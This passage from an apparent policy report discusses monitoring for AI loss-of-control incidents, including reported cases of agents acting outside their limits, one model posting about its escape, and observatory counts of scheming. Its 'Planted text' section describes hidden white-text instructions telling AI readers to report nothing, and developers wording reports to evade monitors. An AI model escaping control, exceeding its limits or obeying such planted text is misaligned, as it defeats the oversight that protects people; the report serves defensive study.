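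The ratings are working assessments based on the literature and the interviews. When Bollinger and colleagues published their framework on 23 June 2026, they stated that nobody had validated it against real incidents because none had been confirmed. Within six weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each disclosed agents that acted outside their intended limits, so researchers now have real cases to test the traces against.

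The best evidence of the intrusion into Hugging Face was unexpected connections in the two companies' own records. Unexpected connections had the lowest feasibility rating of all the traces. In other cases, agents left traces outside internal records. At AISI, an agent approached an open-source maintainer, and the Mythos Preview model posted about its escape. Someone watching those places might have noticed something odd, but would have struggled to tell that an AI evaluation had caused it.

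#### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory already uses the transcript method. Run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, it collects conversations with AI systems that users post on X. Bollinger and colleagues report that it analysed over 183,000 transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one in every 260 transcripts. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Observatory counted over 300 in July, nearly twice as many as in June.

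These numbers show that outsiders can find many reports of misbehaviour without help from developers. They are less useful for measuring how often AI misbehaves. More people were using agents by July, and the news from OpenAI that month may have led users to post things they would once have ignored. Users can also misread or fake a transcript. To separate a change in behaviour from a change in reporting, the observatory would need to know how many conversations took place, and only the developers can provide that figure.

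#### What they recommend

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring network that no single government or AI company controls. They suggest funding it with about $50 million for the first two to three years, mostly from philanthropists. They also want cloud companies to share signs of unusual activity, as banks share signs of fraud. They suggest starting with a pilot in which investigators, AI researchers and specialists from one industry work alongside an organisation that uses AI. Their more routine recommendations include reporting incidents to existing databases and adding rogue-agent scenarios to security exercises.

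Sharing data would help with the reading step, and mixed teams would help with combining facts. The proposal is weakest on the last step, because the network could not make anyone respond. The proposal acknowledges this and presents the network as a source of early warning for governments and AI safety institutes, so it too would need named people who have agreed to answer.

### Government teams for technological surprise

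Langan Riekhof and Lin wrote their May 2026 framework for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. They define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic field and requires a major response. They distinguish six sources of surprise:

- A breakthrough itself, such as penicillin.
- Its timing, as with the first Soviet atomic bomb, which came at least five years earlier than American estimates.
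- A new use, such as hobby drones that drop grenades.
- The speed at which people adopt it, as with smartphones.
- Side effects that appear much later, as with asbestos.
- Its combination with other changes, as when personal computers and then phones opened the internet to ordinary people.

The categories are useful as questions about a finding. An engineer asked whether the compression table is a breakthrough would probably say no and read on, but she is more likely to think about attackers and slow updates if asked who could adopt the model quickly or what else it might combine with. The framework works less well for scoring warnings afterwards, because it counts a surprise as strategic only if it warrants a major response, and Langan Riekhof and Lin admit that whether it does is partly up to policymakers.

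They recommend continuous scanning of papers, patents and commercial activity, and trusted teams of experts who can move quickly when something unexpected appears. They also suggest a version of red teaming in which scientists and engineers take a competitor's position, accept its constraints and build prototypes of what it might make. These exercises fail when participants know too little about the competitor and assume it would act as they would, which is the mistake the Americans made about the BJP.

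A permanent government team that studies foreign AI models could apply these ideas to every important release. Its members would read the technical report in the original language, run the model if it is free to download, and work out what the developer could do next with the chips it has. If such a team had existed when DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, with an expert on the chip rules among its engineers, it would have had eight months to do this work before the shock over R1.

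However, a team that studies only foreign models would miss a great deal. Bollinger and colleagues warn that national security monitoring tends to leave domestic systems unexamined, and the incidents of summer 2026 all came from tests run by American companies or the British government.

Even a good team's conclusions may be unwelcome. Langan Riekhof and Lin therefore suggest putting a devil's advocate among the policymakers as well as the analysts, to make the policymakers prepare for events they consider unlikely. This seems better than the Israeli arrangement, in which the dissenter wrote papers that others didn't have to answer. The advocate would still be less credible because disagreeing is his job, but policymakers need less convincing to prepare a contingency plan than to believe that an attack is coming.

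### AI systems as readers

AI can do much of the reading. Reading 20,000 documents at an hour each would take one person over ten working years, and an AI system can do it in a small fraction of that time. It can also read a Chinese report or a Portuguese filing as easily as an English one, which matters because a team will never have a specialist for every language. Someone who knows the language should still check any passage before anyone acts on it, since a warning may depend on whether an agent "tried" to do something or "did" it.

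In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) identified two especially promising uses for intelligence agencies. AI could track indicators across more data than people can handle, and quickly set out possible consequences after a shock, particularly in places analysts seldom watch. As of April 2025, they found no system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises. They named two obstacles: crises are rare and the records of them patchy, and some crises depend on one person's impulsive decision. Models have improved enormously since then, but neither obstacle is mainly a limitation of the models.

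#### A test against managers

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested language models on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. They chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and predicted which project would raise more. The researchers gave the same task to 346 managers, and asked three investors with business degrees to rank the projects without using any technology.

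A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship with the results. The human forecasts scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and put about 79 percent of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60 percent for the best human. Several other models scored above 0.60, and all of them are now more than a generation behind the current models.

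This is good evidence that AI can make better predictions than experienced people from the same public text, but weaker evidence that it can warn of problems. Every comparison had a winner, which was known once the fundraising closed, whereas an evaluator may be looking for one report in 500 and may wait years to learn whether she was right.

Csaszar and colleagues also found that neither averaging several forecasts nor combining people with AI beat the best single model. But the researchers knew which model was best only after the results came in, so a team that has to choose beforehand may still be safer using several models.

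#### False alarms

Suppose an AI system screens those 20,000 documents, of which 40 matter. It catches 90 percent of the ones that matter and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The team gets 36 hits and about 399 false alarms, so one flagged document in 12 matters. At ten minutes each, people can check them all in about two working weeks, which is well worth doing. If the system wrongly flags 10 percent, only one flagged document in 56 matters and the checking takes about two months. The team should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own documents before relying on the system. It can also measure the misses by including old reports with known findings.

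#### Shared blind spots

Running the system three times may not help much. Three independent readers who each miss 10 percent of important findings would all miss the same one only 0.1 percent of the time, but three copies of one model may miss nearly the same 10 percent. Even models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. If they have all learned that compression is about costs, they will agree with one another and with the evaluator. Giving each system a different question would probably help more than adding another copy. For instance, one could look for changes since the last version while another identifies who could misuse the result.

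#### Planted text

Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise, partly because of corrupted data and deliberate deception by other AI systems. Deception also affects public documents, though some of the other obstacles he lists, such as classification, hardly do. For example, an author can use white text on a white page to hide an instruction telling AI readers to report nothing of concern. A person wouldn't see it, but a system that treats the document's text as instructions might obey it.

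Teams can defend against this trick by having the system read an image of each page as well as the text in the file, and investigating any difference between them. It is harder to defend against a developer who knows what the monitors are looking for and words its report accordingly. Bollinger and colleagues face the same problem with their traces, and they suggest publishing the general method but sharing the detailed signatures only with practitioners. A team could do the same with its indicator list, although outsiders would then find it harder to point out what it leaves out.
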